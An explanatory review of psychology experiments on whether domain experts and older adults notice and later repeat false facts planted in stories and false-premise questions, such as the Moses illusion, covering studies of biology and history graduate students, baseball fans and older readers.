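# How far domain expertise and age protect readers from learning errors in text

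## How experiments separate knowing a fact, noticing an error and repeating it

People often fail to notice that a statement they read is false, and some later repeat it as fact, even though they knew the correct fact beforehand. Cognitive psychologists have studied this since the early 1980s, mostly by putting general-knowledge errors into stories and quiz questions. The results matter wherever people rely on a knowledgeable reader to catch errors. Such readers include peer reviewers at journals, doctors who read the output of clinical AI, and expert raters, whom AI developers pay to judge AI answers in the field they trained in.

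Lisa Fazio, a psychologist at Vanderbilt University, described one of the stories in The Conversation in 2018. Its narrator has a summer job at a planetarium and must go through "all the regular astronomical facts", including that Saturn is the largest planet. The largest planet is actually Jupiter. A reader who knows this may still read on, because the passage is about a tedious job and the sentence sounds like something from a planetarium. Later, the reader takes a trivia test that includes a question about the largest planet among others unrelated to the story. Some readers then answer "Saturn". Many do not, but Fazio and her colleagues reliably find that people who have read the false sentence give the right answer less often and the wrong one more often.

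The sentence about Saturn is a planted error, a false statement that researchers deliberately put into a text or question to count the readers who notice it and those who repeat it. The experiments measure three things about each error. Knowledge is having the correct fact in memory. Detection is noticing and marking the error while reading. Reproduction, which researchers usually call suggestibility, is giving the planted error as the answer to a later question. None of these determines the others. A reader who knows about Jupiter can miss the error and still write "Jupiter" on the test, and a reader who objects to the sentence about Saturn can still write "Saturn" later.

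Measuring how often readers repeat an error also requires a baseline, because some people already believed that Saturn is the largest planet before reading the story. Researchers therefore compare people who read the false claim with people who read a version of the story without it.

### Stories and false-premise questions

Most of this research uses two tasks. In the story task, which goes back to *Learning Facts From Fiction* (Marsh, Meade and Roediger, 2003), people read short stories that contain true and false information about the real world, then take a general knowledge test after a delay. The task measures whether readers repeat the errors. To measure whether they notice them, the experimenter must also ask them to mark errors as they read.

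The other task uses false-premise questions, also called distorted questions, which take something untrue for granted. The standard example is "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" In the Bible it was Noah. Experimenters tell participants to answer the sound questions and to reply "can't say", or something similar, to the faulty ones. Answering "two" despite knowing that it was Noah is called the Moses illusion. The reply shows whether the person detected the error, and experimenters can add a later test to measure whether the person repeats it.

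The sound questions in the mix measure how often participants raise false alarms, and a detection rate means little without that figure. A participant who has grown suspicious can catch more errors simply by objecting more often, to good questions as well as bad ones. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002), a doctoral thesis that tabulates two decades of these experiments, attributes several apparent improvements in detection at least partly to this kind of shift, including those from printing the key word in capitals.

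### Why the timing of a knowledge check matters

A reader who writes that Saturn is the largest planet after seeing this in a text may never have known the answer and so learned a falsehood, or may have known it was Jupiter and repeated the error anyway. Researchers tell these cases apart with a knowledge check, a test before or after the reading that shows which of the relevant facts each participant knows. When participants know the fact but still miss the error, psychologists call it knowledge neglect. *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, a paper on how repetition makes statements seem truer, uses the term to mean a failure to rely on stored knowledge.

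Most Moses experiments check what participants know at the end, after they have read the faulty question. Suppose a participant knows that Noah took the animals on the ark, misses the error, answers "two", and is asked some minutes later who took them. If the faulty question has left "Moses" in mind, the participant may write "Moses". The experimenter then scores the fact as unknown and drops the earlier answer from the analysis, although the experiment was meant to find such cases. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010), in *Memory and the Moses illusion*, found that errors people had overlooked did turn up more often in their later answers, and concluded that the usual analyses probably underestimate the illusion.

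Checking knowledge first avoids this, but it may remind people of the facts just before they read. The risk looks modest if the check is an ordinary quiz. *Recent study, but not retrieval, of knowledge protects against learning errors* found that participants were better protected when they had studied the correct answers a few minutes before reading, but not when they had to retrieve the answers from memory. Leaving a week or two between the check and the story reduces the risk further.

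### How often people miss the error

Erickson and Mattson published the first Moses experiments in 1981. Popular accounts usually give their result as 80%, one of two quite different figures in circulation. In Fazio's version in The Conversation, this is the share of participants who failed to notice the error in one question, even though the experimenters had warned them about faulty questions and shown them an example, and even though they later correctly said who took the animals on the ark.

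Erickson and Mattson used four false-premise questions, however. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, report that people who had the relevant knowledge missed the error in 52.3% of answers across all four, and Büttner's table has the same number. A typical participant therefore missed about two of the four errors. This is compatible with the 80% for the Moses question. If both figures come from the same experiment and each question carries equal weight, the other three questions averaged about 43%, and the Moses question was unusually misleading. The 52.3% figure is the better estimate of how often informed readers miss a planted error, though four questions are too few to make it reliable.

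The rate also depends on the task. When Erickson and Mattson turned their questions into statements for people to judge true or false, it fell to 26.5%. Later experiments with questions have mostly found rates between a quarter and a half. Fazio, in *Fact or Fake?*, reports 41% for Duke University undergraduates who had shown that they knew the facts. Much depends on how similar the false term is to the true one, since readers tend to miss errors that are "close enough" (Marsh and Yang, 2017, *Believing Things That Are Not True*).

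### Politeness, ignorance and money

Someone who answers "two" to "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" might have noticed that it should say Noah and answered anyway to be helpful. Reder and Kusbit tested this in 1991 by telling some participants to overlook small errors and others to object to them. If people normally notice the error and ignore it, objecting should be easier because it skips a step. But participants told to object were slower and made more mistakes.

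Speckmann and Unkelbach tested the same suspicion by including the correct reply among the options for every question. Each of their 40 questions, half of them faulty, came with four options: the answer that would fit the sound version (the "illusory" answer when the question was faulty), a plainly wrong answer, "can't say" and "don't know". In the first experiment, 98 students picked the illusory answer for an average of 9.74 of the 20 faulty questions. They understood the task, since they chose "can't say" for 7.88 of the faulty questions and only 2.12 of the sound ones. In a second experiment, with 200 online participants, the correct option for faulty questions read "This question can't be answered in this form", and people still gave the illusory answer more than half the time.

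That second experiment ended with open questions to check participants' knowledge, such as which biblical figure took the animals on the ark. Participants knew the key term in 73.2% of cases. When Speckmann and Unkelbach excluded every question for which a participant had lacked the fact, the rate of illusory answers fell from 54% to 52%, so ignorance explains very little of the effect. The check came after the faulty questions, which may have made participants miss some facts they had known before, as Bottoms and colleagues describe.

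Speckmann and Unkelbach tested the remaining possible explanation, lack of effort, in two further experiments with 613 students in total. One group gained 15 cents for each correct answer and lost 15 cents for each wrong one. A second group gained or lost 30 cents per answer, so they could earn up to €12 on top of a flat €4, and a third group had no money at stake. Choosing "don't know" cost nothing. The table gives the combined averages for the 20 faulty questions; the small remainder in each row went to the plainly wrong option.

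| Stake per answer | Answered as if sound | Rejected as unanswerable | Skipped with "don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.92 | 8.75 | 1.75 |
| 15 cents | 8.24 | 8.96 | 2.28 |
| 30 cents | 7.78 | 9.13 | 2.37 |

The highest stake reduced illusory answers by roughly one out of 20. The trend was statistically significant in one experiment and in the pooled data, but not in the other experiment alone. The number of correct answers across all 40 questions did not change reliably, but skipping increased. Participants with money at risk became more cautious about answering but hardly any better at seeing what was wrong with the question. The payment scheme encouraged this caution, because mistakes cost money and skips did not. A scheme that paid only for errors found might produce a different result, and €12 is a modest sum. Still, the students accepted more than a third of the faulty questions,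 even though the right option was always in front of them and they had a reason to choose it.

### Readers who look for errors sentence by sentence

Stories give similar results, and most attempts to make readers more watchful have failed. In the first experiment of Marsh and Fazio (2006), *Learning errors from fiction*, warning readers that the stories contained errors did not make them repeat fewer of those errors. In the second, every participant received a warning, and some read a version written at the level of a twelve-year-old, which was meant to leave them more attention for checking but did not help. When Fazio and her colleagues gave listeners more time by slowing down a recorded reading of the stories, the listeners repeated more of the errors afterwards. In Eslick, Fazio and Marsh (2011), *Ironic effects of drawing attention to story errors*, printing the critical information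 in red and telling readers to attend to it also led them to repeat more errors.

Repeatedly judging whether the text contained errors did help readers. In the third experiment of *Learning errors from fiction*, students pressed a key each time they detected an error, and they later reproduced fewer errors, though still some. Fazio gives detection figures for a task of this type in The Conversation. Participants who checked the stories sentence by sentence caught about 30% of the errors, although they should have been able to catch at least 70% with what they knew. Her article does not name the experiment, and she and Marsh used such tasks in more than one paper, so the figures probably come from the 2006 study.

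Readers had the knowledge to find an estimated 70% of the errors but marked only 30%. Even though their whole task was to find errors, they found at most about three in seven of those they knew enough to find. Most real reading is less favourable to finding errors, because readers don't stop to judge each sentence. Marking an error mostly protected readers from repeating it. Dreyer (2013), summarising the 2006 study on a blog about the psychology of fiction, reports that on the test, readers repeated 5% of the errors they had acknowledged.

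### Knowing the fact gave no protection

*Creating illusions of knowledge* (Fazio, Barber and colleagues, 2013) is the study hardest to reconcile with the idea that prior knowledge protects readers from learning errors. Participants answered general-knowledge questions two weeks before reading stories with planted errors, such as the claim that Franklin invented the light bulb. On a later test, they repeated errors from the stories in response to questions they had originally answered correctly, even those they had answered with the highest confidence. The stories had as large an effect on facts people had known as on facts they had not.

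The design shows only that having the right answer in memory did not stop these participants from giving a wrong one they had read. Abendroth and Richter (2026), in *More than true or false*, go further and say the participants came to consider the false information true. But a person who writes "Franklin" on a quiz may have changed their mind about who invented the light bulb, or may have written the first name that came to mind because they had read it recently.

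Groups with more knowledge tend to repeat fewer errors than groups with less. Older adults, who tend to know more general facts than students, usually repeat fewer story errors, although Marsh, Balota and Roediger found in *Learning facts from fiction*, their study of ageing and early dementia, that healthy older adults picked up some. Cantor and Marsh (2017) gave biology and history graduate students faulty questions from both fields, and each group did better on questions from its own field.

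Fazio and colleagues compared facts that people knew with facts the same people did not know, whereas the studies of expertise and age compare people who differ in much more than whether they know a given fact. An expert may hold a fact more firmly, connect it to more related knowledge, or read material from the field more skeptically. Firmness alone does not easily explain why expertise would protect readers, since the students in the 2013 study absorbed errors even about the facts they were surest of.

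## Biology and history graduate students tested in their own field

Psychologists long assumed that experts would not fall for a false-premise question about their own subject, because they thought readers overlook an error only when their grasp of the fact is weak. Reder and Cleeremans, for example, predicted in 1990 that people with biblical training would spot the mistake in the Moses question. Marsh, Cantor and Brashier (2016), in *Believing that Humans Swallow Spiders in Their Sleep*, a chapter in a volume edited by Ross, point out that experts rely on rules of thumb in many other tasks, which is a reason to doubt the assumption. Cantor and Marsh (2017) tested it directly in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*.

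Cantor and Marsh gave biology and history graduate students questions from both fields, some with false premises. One example is "Water contains two atoms of helium and how many atoms of oxygen?", where helium should be hydrogen. Another is "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?", where oil should be gold, because the forty-niners were prospectors in the California gold rush. Cantor and Marsh told the students to watch for errors as they answered, and in one version of the task they also bolded and underlined the key words. A later general knowledge test measured how often the students gave the planted errors as answers.

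Biology and history graduate students were better at detecting errors in their own field and less likely to reproduce them on a later test. But according to Marsh, Cantor and Brashier, they missed about a third of the errors in their own field and reproduced a small portion of those on the test.

The chapter gives no matching figure for non-experts, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The nearest comparison is the 41% that Fazio reports for Duke undergraduates, which would make the experts only slightly better. This comparison is rough because the questions were different and because Fazio's figure leaves out facts the undergraduates did not know, while the experts' figure of one third may include some facts they did not know.

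### What the crossed design rules out

Each group was expert in one field and novice in the other, and each caught more errors than the other group in its own field. A difference in care or motivation doesn't explain this, because the more careful or motivated group would have caught more errors in both fields. Nor does a difference in how easy the errors were to spot, because both groups would then have done better in the easier field.

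The design does not show why reading in one's own field helps. Students may simply know more of the facts there. Suppose, using invented numbers, that biology students know 95% of the biology facts and history students know 65%, and that both groups notice the error in two thirds of the cases where they know the fact. The biology students would then catch 63% of the biology errors and the history students 43%, a gap of 20 points, even though the biology students were no better at using what they know.

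An experiment with undergraduates suggests that knowing more facts does not fully explain such a gap. The sentence-by-sentence task in *Learning errors from fiction* used facts from an earlier survey, half of them known by 70% of people and half by only 15%. The table gives Marsh, Cantor and Brashier's figures for the share of sentences that students marked as containing an error. Neutral sentences mentioned the topic without stating the fact correctly or incorrectly.

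| Type of fact | Sentence with the planted error | Sentence with the correct fact | Neutral sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 35% | 17% | 26% |
| Little known | 31% | 26% | 17% |

The students marked only slightly more errors about well-known facts than about obscure ones. They also wrongly marked fewer correct sentences when the fact was well known, so knowledge looks more useful if these false alarms are counted. That advantage disappears when the neutral sentences are the baseline. Marsh, Cantor and Brashier add that later experiments also suggested no advantage in detecting errors that contradicted known facts. Errors may be harder to catch in stories than in quiz questions, because readers are busy following a plot. Even so, if a large difference in knowledge mattered so little in stories, the experts' advantage probably depends on more than the number of facts they know.

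Part of the explanation may be how experts organise their knowledge. The chapter cites research in which bird experts told warblers from finches faster than novices did, and in which physicists sorted problems by the principle involved while novices grouped them by surface features, such as a block on a slope. Experts draw sharper distinctions between similar concepts and link each one to more of the others. This could help them catch errors if readers miss a false term when it is close enough to the true one. A historian may think of hydrogen and helium as two light gases from school chemistry. A biologist works with hydrogen bonds and hydrogen ions, so helium in a water molecule should seem much stranger. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why a trained biologist does better than a student who knows one isolated fact.

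People may also be quicker to object to questions in their own field, including questions with no errors. *Don't overthink it*, a study of people looking for errors in diagrams of business processes, found that experts reported more non-existent errors than novices did. It suggests that experts expect more defects and read too much into simple material. If biology graduate students treated biology questions the same way, part of their higher detection rate would come from general suspicion. The later test is some evidence against this, because objecting to a question without a specific reason would not stop someone from writing "helium" afterwards. But the test is not conclusive, because knowing the right answer well would stop them.

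### Why experts still miss errors

An expert might miss "helium" by skimming, since someone who has read about the composition of water hundreds of times has little reason to look at every word. The version with the key words in bold and underlined tested this. If experts were skipping those words, the formatting should have helped them more than it helped the non-experts. It did not, and experts still missed marked errors. However, people can look straight at a word without comparing it with what they know, and the formatting could not make them do the comparison.

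Cantor and Marsh conclude that experts, like everyone else, often judge whether something is true without retrieving the fact from memory. They use shortcuts, such as accepting a statement that seems about right. These shortcuts save effort and usually give the correct answer, since most statements people encounter are true and ordinary speech is full of harmless slips. On this account, years of study make a fact easier to retrieve, but an expert may still fail to retrieve it when a question assumes something that contradicts it.

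The main alternative explanation is that the experts didn't know the correct facts. A biology graduate student almost certainly knows that water contains hydrogen, but a student of medieval France may never have studied the gold rush. If the experts didn't know 10% of the facts and missed every error involving them, they would still have missed about 26% of the errors they knew enough to catch. Ignorance could explain all the misses only if they didn't know a third of the facts, which seems unlikely because Cantor and Marsh chose material that experts would probably have met many times. The online participants in Speckmann and Unkelbach's study knew far fewer of the facts, yet removing the unknown ones barely changed the rate of illusory answers. Gaps in knowledge therefore probably explain some of the errors the experts missed, but not most of them.

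Experts are unlikely to notice an error and answer anyway, to be helpful, when the instructions ask them to look for errors. The earlier experiments on politeness and payment also found little sign of this. The errors that the experts later repeated suggest that they had missed them, since people seldom repeat an error they have noticed. But this evidence is limited because the experts repeated only a few of the errors they missed.

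A more plausible variant is that experts sometimes correct the question without realising it. A biologist may see "helium", understand "hydrogen" and answer "one". This would count as a missed error but leave the biologist's knowledge intact, which might help explain why experts repeat so few of the errors they miss. It is still a failure for someone whose job is to correct a text for other people, because the next reader may not know enough to make the correction.

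### Experts who recognise sentences they never read

Expertise also leads to some mistakes that novices are less likely to make. In a 1980 study by Arkes and Harkness, students training as speech and hearing therapists read a list of symptoms typical of Down's syndrome. Those who recognised the condition later falsely remembered typical symptoms that were not on the list.

Arkes and Freedman (1984), in *A demonstration of the costs and benefits of expertise in recognition memory*, looked for the same effect in baseball fans. They compared the 16 students who scored highest on a 45-question baseball quiz, averaging 37 correct answers, with 16 from the bottom, who averaged about three. All the students read four short baseball stories. Half an hour later, they rated sentences on a scale from 1 (certain the exact sentence had appeared) to 7 (certain it had not).

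The experts did better when the altered sentence had no special connection to the original, such as when a player moved up to third base instead of second. They did worse when the new wording meant the same thing. In one story the infielders expected a "sacrifice", and the test sentence said "bunt", which in that situation is nearly the same play. In another story, a runner scored from third base while the fielders attempted a double play. The story did not say that the double play failed and the batter reached first base safely, but a fan can work this out. On average, the experts rated the sentence about the batter at 2.6, leaning towards having read it, while the novices rated it at 3.8.

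One story contained a mistake by the researchers that proved useful. A manager brings in a new pitcher to face a left-handed hitter, and the false test sentence described the pitcher as right-handed. Experts know that managers usually choose a left-hander in this situation, and they rejected the sentence more firmly than the novices did, with an average rating of 4.7 against 3.4. Their knowledge led them to accept a false sentence that fitted what they would have inferred and to reject one that conflicted with it.

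A second experiment compared students from Ohio and Oregon on stories set in Ohio. The Ohio students were worse at telling whether a story had mentioned "the river" or "the Ohio River", because they knew which river it was. They showed no reliable disadvantage with synonyms this time. The synonym and inference sentences each came from only two stories per experiment, so individual test items strongly influenced those results.

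These mistakes differ from missing a planted error because the experts were right about the facts and wrong only about what they had read. The batter did reach first base, and the river was the Ohio. The sentence about the right-handed pitcher is closer to a planted error because it clashed with what the experts knew, and expertise helped in that case. False recognition is more of a risk when something is missing from a text. A specialist who mentally supplies an omitted step in an argument may later believe that the author included it. Arkes and Freedman suggest that this could also make experts overconfident, because they would remember more supporting evidence than they had seen.

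Experts may falsely recognize some items because they are more willing to say they saw them, not because their memory is weaker. In a 2007 study by Castel and colleagues, football experts who had studied some team names were more likely than novices to "remember" teams that were not on the list. Johnson, Simpson and Brady (2025) tested the same idea in a conference poster, *The Not-So-Dark Side of Expertise*, using team logos and fans of American football and ice hockey. The fans again made more false alarms in their own sport. This could mean that their memory for those logos was weaker, or that they needed less familiarity before answering "I saw this" (a lower response criterion).

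To distinguish weaker memory from a change of criterion, the researchers plotted correct recognitions against false alarms on a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Weaker memory would give a lower curve, with fewer correct recognitions for the same number of false alarms, while a change of criterion only moves a person along the same curve. The fans' memory was equally strong in both sports, but in their own sport they said "I saw this" more often, both to logos they had studied and to logos they had not. Every logo was already familiar, and they could not tell whether the familiarity came from the experiment or from years of watching games. When the researchers used photographs of games that the fans had not seen before, the fans remembered those from their own sport better.

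A lower criterion, meaning a general readiness to say "I read this", does not easily explain Arkes and Freedman's results. In the synonym stories, the baseball experts were more inclined than the novices to accept the substitutes but less sure about the original sentences. A lower criterion would have made them surer of the originals, and would also have led them to accept the right-handed pitcher. The logo results suggest that experts can lose track of where they met something familiar, and the baseball results suggest that they can also mistake their own inferences for the author's words.

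### Claiming to know terms that do not exist

People also associate expertise with overclaiming, or claiming to know something that does not exist. In *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (2015), Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning tested whether people who think they know a subject overclaim more often. In one experiment, described by Medical Xpress in *Self-proclaimed experts more vulnerable to the illusion of knowledge* (2015), 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms, including three invented ones: "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit". The more people thought they knew about finance, the more they claimed to know about the invented terms.

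Warning people that some terms were fictitious did not weaken this relationship, so the claims were probably not just an attempt to impress. In another experiment, an easy quiz about famous American cities made some participants feel more knowledgeable about geography. They then claimed more familiarity with places that did not exist, such as Cashmere, Oregon, than people who had taken a hard quiz or none.

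In *Experts are especially prone to claiming they know more than they do*, written for the British Psychological Society, Fradera (2015) explains how this might happen. A person who knows the words "metabolic" and "retrograde" may find "meta-toxin" and "retroplex" somewhat familiar, and someone confident in their biology can easily mistake that feeling for knowledge. But Fradera's headline overstates the result. The experiments linked overclaiming to how expert people thought they were, and in the finance studies this held regardless of how much they knew.

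The same researchers later found that actual expertise has the opposite effect. In *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) combined 17 of their own studies and found that people who knew more about a topic overclaimed less. They found the same when they compared experts with novices in medicine and developmental psychology. The protection was modest, and strongest among people who considered themselves experts.

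The more knowledgeable people also judged the terms more automatically, and more automatic judgements tended to be more accurate. The less knowledgeable tended to deliberate, and may have persuaded themselves that an invented term was familiar. Cantor and Marsh, by contrast, blame experts' quick judgements for the errors they miss. The difference may lie in the material. "Retroplex" should seem unfamiliar to a biologist because it has no place in biology, so a fast impression is a good guide. "Helium" is a real, familiar word that is wrong only in that sentence, so the biologist has to compare the sentence with a particular fact to catch the error. If this is right, experts should be better at catching an invented drug than a real drug named for the wrong disease.

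### How far graduate students stand in for senior specialists

Most of the experts in these experiments were students or sports fans. Graduate students in biology have far more training than the baseball experts, who were undergraduates with high quiz scores, but far less than a professor or a consultant physician. The extra training may not matter much for facts as basic as the composition of water. A graduate student already knows such facts thoroughly, and if the problem is failing to retrieve them, another twenty years of using them may not help.

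A 1988 spelling experiment by Brown also suggests that long practice gives limited protection against errors. Brown first checked that participants could spell certain words, then exposed them to misspellings. On a later test, they tended to switch from the correct spelling to a wrong one, although they had probably read and written the correct one hundreds of times. Marsh, Cantor and Brashier relate the experiment to the experience of teachers marking error-ridden work.

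Senior specialists may still have an advantage that students lack, because they have spent years checking other people's work and may know which mistakes are common in their field. Wincza and colleagues (2025) tested radiologists and radiographers on visual illusions, including the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which surrounding circles change how large a central circle appears. *Radiologists less susceptible to visual illusions* (AuntMinnie) reports that the experts scored 0.49 on this illusion, against 0.29 for non-experts. Radiography students did no better than psychology students, so the benefit in that task appeared only in people who were already qualified. This is weak evidence about reading, since judging the size of a circle is very different from checking a sentence against memory, but it is a reason not to assume that the graduate students' one-third applies to all experts.

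Specialisation could favour graduate students over senior experts. A senior historian may know one region and period in depth but have read little about the rest since university. Questions drawn from all of history would then test some of that historian's oldest knowledge, while a graduate student might have studied the same material only a few years earlier. A specialist's performance probably depends on both seniority and how close the error is to the specialist's own area.

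## Older adults given false facts in stories and questions

Senior specialists are usually older than graduate students, and ageing changes memory in ways that matter for planted errors. General knowledge holds steady or grows with age, while memory for particular events and experiences (episodic memory) gets worse. The review *Understanding How Prior Knowledge Influences Memory in Older Adults* argues that knowledge can make up for some of this decline but sometimes misleads older people. A seventy-year-old is more likely than a student to know that Jupiter is the largest planet, but less likely to remember whether a claim about Saturn came from a textbook or a short story.

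Older adults' extra knowledge should help protect them against planted errors. Their weaker memory for events could help or hurt. A reader who forgets the whole story can't repeat the error in it, but one who remembers the error "Saturn" and forgets where it came from may take it for a fact.

### Whether older readers resist errors or forget them

Marsh and colleagues (2005) compared healthy younger adults, healthy older adults, and people with very mild or mild dementia of the Alzheimer type. Everyone listened to and read fictional stories that contained correct and incorrect facts about the world, then took a general knowledge test. When a story included a correct and fairly well-known fact, all three groups became better at answering the matching question. The incorrect facts led healthy older adults to give more wrong answers, but the effect was smaller than in the younger group.

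The dementia group's results suggest that greater knowledge may not explain why the older adults resisted the errors. The stories also had less effect on participants with dementia, and affected them most when something in the situation reminded them that the stories might contain the answers. These participants were unlikely to be especially good at rejecting false statements, and probably remembered less of the stories by the time they took the test.

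Marsh and colleagues concluded that the benefits of the stories depended on activating knowledge people already had, while the harms depended more on episodic memory. This makes sense for the question about the largest planet. A story that correctly mentions Jupiter can make a known fact easier to retrieve, even if the reader has forgotten the story. But a reader who knows the fact has never stored "Saturn" as the answer, so writing it on the test requires some memory of the false sentence. People who remember little of what they read will therefore repeat few errors, whatever they know. Healthy older adults have a milder form of this memory weakness, so the 2005 result alone does not show how much of their advantage came from knowledge and how much from forgetting.

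*Age differences in suggestibility to contradictions of demonstrated knowledge* (Umanath, 2016) used three experiments to try to separate these explanations. Younger and older adults again met errors in fictional stories, and the older adults again repeated fewer of them. If forgetting the stories explained this, the older adults should also have learned fewer new facts from them, but their new learning was not reduced. Umanath took this as a sign that failures of episodic memory played a smaller part.

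The older adults also knew more of the facts to begin with, but this was not their only advantage. When knowledge was "stably accessible", meaning that a person could retrieve it reliably, older adults relied on it more heavily than younger adults did after reading something different in a story. This reduced the number of errors they repeated.

This may help explain why, in *Creating illusions of knowledge*, students repeated errors about facts they had been sure of two weeks earlier. Knowing a fact protects people only if they use it when answering, and older adults seem to do this more consistently. The reason is less clear. They may trust recent reading less, or they may have used the facts so often over the decades that the right answer comes to mind first.

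Older adults could remember less of a story's wording than younger adults and still learn as many new facts from it, because knowledge helps people learn. Someone who knows a lot of astronomy, for example, has more to connect a new astronomical fact to. Equal learning therefore makes forgetting less likely as the main explanation but does not rule it out as a partial one.

### Knowledge that people can reach only some of the time

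Someone who cannot say who wrote the play *Our Town* may never have learned the name, or may be temporarily unable to recall it. Psychologists call facts that a person has stored but cannot currently retrieve "marginal knowledge." Older people report more of these lapses than younger people, including names on the tip of the tongue, but they are also likely to recover the answer later. In Umanath's 2016 experiments, older adults regained access to more facts over an hour than younger adults did.

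*Older adults recover more marginal knowledge and use feedback more effectively* (Umanath, Barrett and colleagues, 2023) reports three further experiments on these lapses. In the first, 56 students from two American colleges and 33 older people from the surrounding communities answered 100 general knowledge questions. Seventy were difficult, and younger adults in an earlier survey had answered only about a quarter of these correctly. When participants could not answer, they typed either "don't know" or "don't remember". After five minutes of arithmetic or Sudoku, they took a multiple-choice test on the same questions, with five options for each.

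Both age groups did better on questions they had marked "don't remember" than on those they had marked "don't know", so people can tell to some extent whether they have forgotten a fact or never knew it. But the older adults tended to get more of their "don't know" questions right on the second attempt than the younger adults did. They may have found it less embarrassing to say they had never known something than to admit forgetting it, or they may have been better at guessing. In the third experiment, some online participants had to produce the answers themselves on both tests and never saw the correct answers in between. The older adults among them still recovered some facts.

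A knowledge check can therefore underestimate what an older participant knows, even when it comes before the story. A retired teacher might fail to name the largest planet on Monday, read the story, and remember the answer on Tuesday. The teacher would then seem to have resisted an error about an unknown fact. Conversely, a participant who named Jupiter on the check may be unable to recall it on the later test, and may write "Saturn" because the story brought that name to mind. Umanath's result for stably accessible knowledge is valuable because these fluctuations cannot easily explain it.

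### Missing more errors but repeating fewer

The evidence on whether older adults notice errors more often is mixed. Goring (2023), a doctoral dissertation on age and false-premise questions, cites Umanath and Marsh (2012) as finding that younger and older adults detect such errors at about the same rate. If older adults notice no more errors than younger adults but repeat fewer of them, their advantage must arise after reading. It probably comes mostly from errors they missed, because readers seldom repeat an error they have marked, which leaves little room for an age difference when both groups have caught the error.

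An experiment using the Moses question and others like it tested whether older adults' strong general knowledge would protect them from the illusion. Older adults fell for it more often than younger adults did, but they were less likely to give the planted errors as answers afterwards, and falling for the illusion did not affect their later memory. They were also more likely than younger adults to recover from a faulty question and give the correct answer later.

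These results are compatible because the faulty question and the later one require different things. A participant who hears the Moses question has to give a number. "Two" comes to mind easily, and the participant can say it without thinking about who built the ark. To catch the error, the participant must stop and compare the name in the question with the name in memory, which isn't necessary for finding a number. The later question asks directly who took the animals on the ark, so the participant must retrieve a name. "Noah", which an older adult may have heard in this story for sixty years, then competes with "Moses", which came up once a few minutes earlier.

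Older adults could therefore be worse at noticing errors but better at avoiding repeating them. They may be less likely to compare a question with what they know while they are busy understanding and answering it, but more likely to rely on their own knowledge when someone asks for the fact itself. The graduate students tested by Cantor and Marsh showed a similar pattern in their own fields, missing many errors but repeating few.

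The Duke experiment ended with a knowledge check on some facts that participants had encountered in faulty questions and others that had not come up before. Comparing answers on the two sets of facts shows how much the faulty questions interfered. The table gives the share each group answered correctly.

| Age group | Facts not met earlier | Facts met in a faulty question |
|---|---|---|
| Older adults | 84% | 77% |
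| Younger adults | 74% | 66% |

The faulty questions reduced correct answers by seven points among older adults and eight among younger adults, which the researchers treated as a similar effect. A knowledge test given after the reading therefore underestimates both groups' knowledge by about the same amount, so it should not create a false difference between them. Even after exposure to the errors, the older adults knew slightly more than the younger adults did without exposure.

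The seven-point drop and the finding that missing an error left older adults' later memory unaffected can both be true, because a person can lose a correct answer without repeating the error. Someone who leaves the question about the ark blank, or writes "Abraham", scores lower on the knowledge check but is not counted as repeating "Moses". The check also includes faulty questions that participants had caught. Older adults were less likely to repeat the errors, but the faulty questions could still interfere with what they knew.

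### Catching more and missing more at the same time

Goring tested 114 younger adults (average age 25) and 89 older adults (average age 66). Participants answered sound and faulty questions and later took a knowledge check. Goring's standard example of an overlooked error is a question that asks where to bury the survivors of a plane crash on a state border. Many people start thinking about the law, although they know that survivors aren't buried.

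Goring counted caught and missed errors separately, and older adults had more of both. Goring attributes this to their greater knowledge, which meant they were able to recognise more of the errors and so had more chances to catch or overlook one.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that younger adults know the facts behind 12 of 20 faulty questions and older adults know the facts behind 16. If both groups catch half of the errors they know enough to catch, the younger adults catch six and miss six, while the older adults catch eight and miss eight. The older adults catch more errors and also miss more, although the two groups are equally watchful. The remaining questions, eight for the younger adults and four for the older adults, count as neither catches nor misses, because a person who doesn't know the fact cannot fall for the illusion.

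If the researchers in the Duke experiment counted misses as a share of all faulty questions, the same arithmetic would account for some of the extra errors that older adults missed. If they counted only the questions whose answers each participant knew, older adults really were less likely to use the knowledge they had.

Participants in Goring's study caught more errors when the questions had a complicated sentence structure. This widened the older adults' lead in catching errors, but they still tended to miss more as well. Goring relates the result to earlier evidence that people notice more errors when a text is harder to read.

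Goring also gave participants tests of reasoning and of accumulated knowledge, which psychologists call crystallised intelligence. Scores on tests of rational thinking best predicted how well younger adults caught errors, while accumulated knowledge was the best predictor among older adults. In a statistical analysis, differences in knowledge could account for all of the older adults' lead in catching errors. This cannot prove that knowledge caused the lead, because Goring did not change what anyone knew, but it gives no reason to think that age makes people better at noticing errors apart from what they have learned.

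Umanath's story experiments, by contrast, suggest that older and younger adults differ in more than how much they know. When both groups could reliably retrieve the facts, older adults still relied on them more. Knowing more may be enough to explain why older adults sometimes catch more errors, but their lower rate of repeating errors also seems to depend on how they use that knowledge.

### Errors about events that people witnessed

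Older adults resist false statements about the world better than younger adults do, but they are more easily misled about events they saw. Psychologists study this with the misinformation paradigm, which they developed to understand how reliable eyewitnesses are. Participants see an event, read or hear an account that changes some of its details, and then answer questions about what they saw.

In *A meta-analysis of false memory in healthy and pathological cognitive aging*, Huan, Otgaar and colleagues (2026) combined 414 results from 150 articles and found that older adults formed more false memories than younger adults, whether or not someone suggested the false detail. For suggested false memories, the difference was 0.46 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.67). If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the average older adult has more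 of these false memories than about two thirds of younger adults.

The gap was similar, at 0.54, for false memories that arise without any suggestion. In a common test, people study a list of related words, such as "vegetable", "juice", "berry" and "banana", and later remember seeing "fruit", which was not on the list. The baseball experts made a similar error when they remembered sentences they had only inferred.

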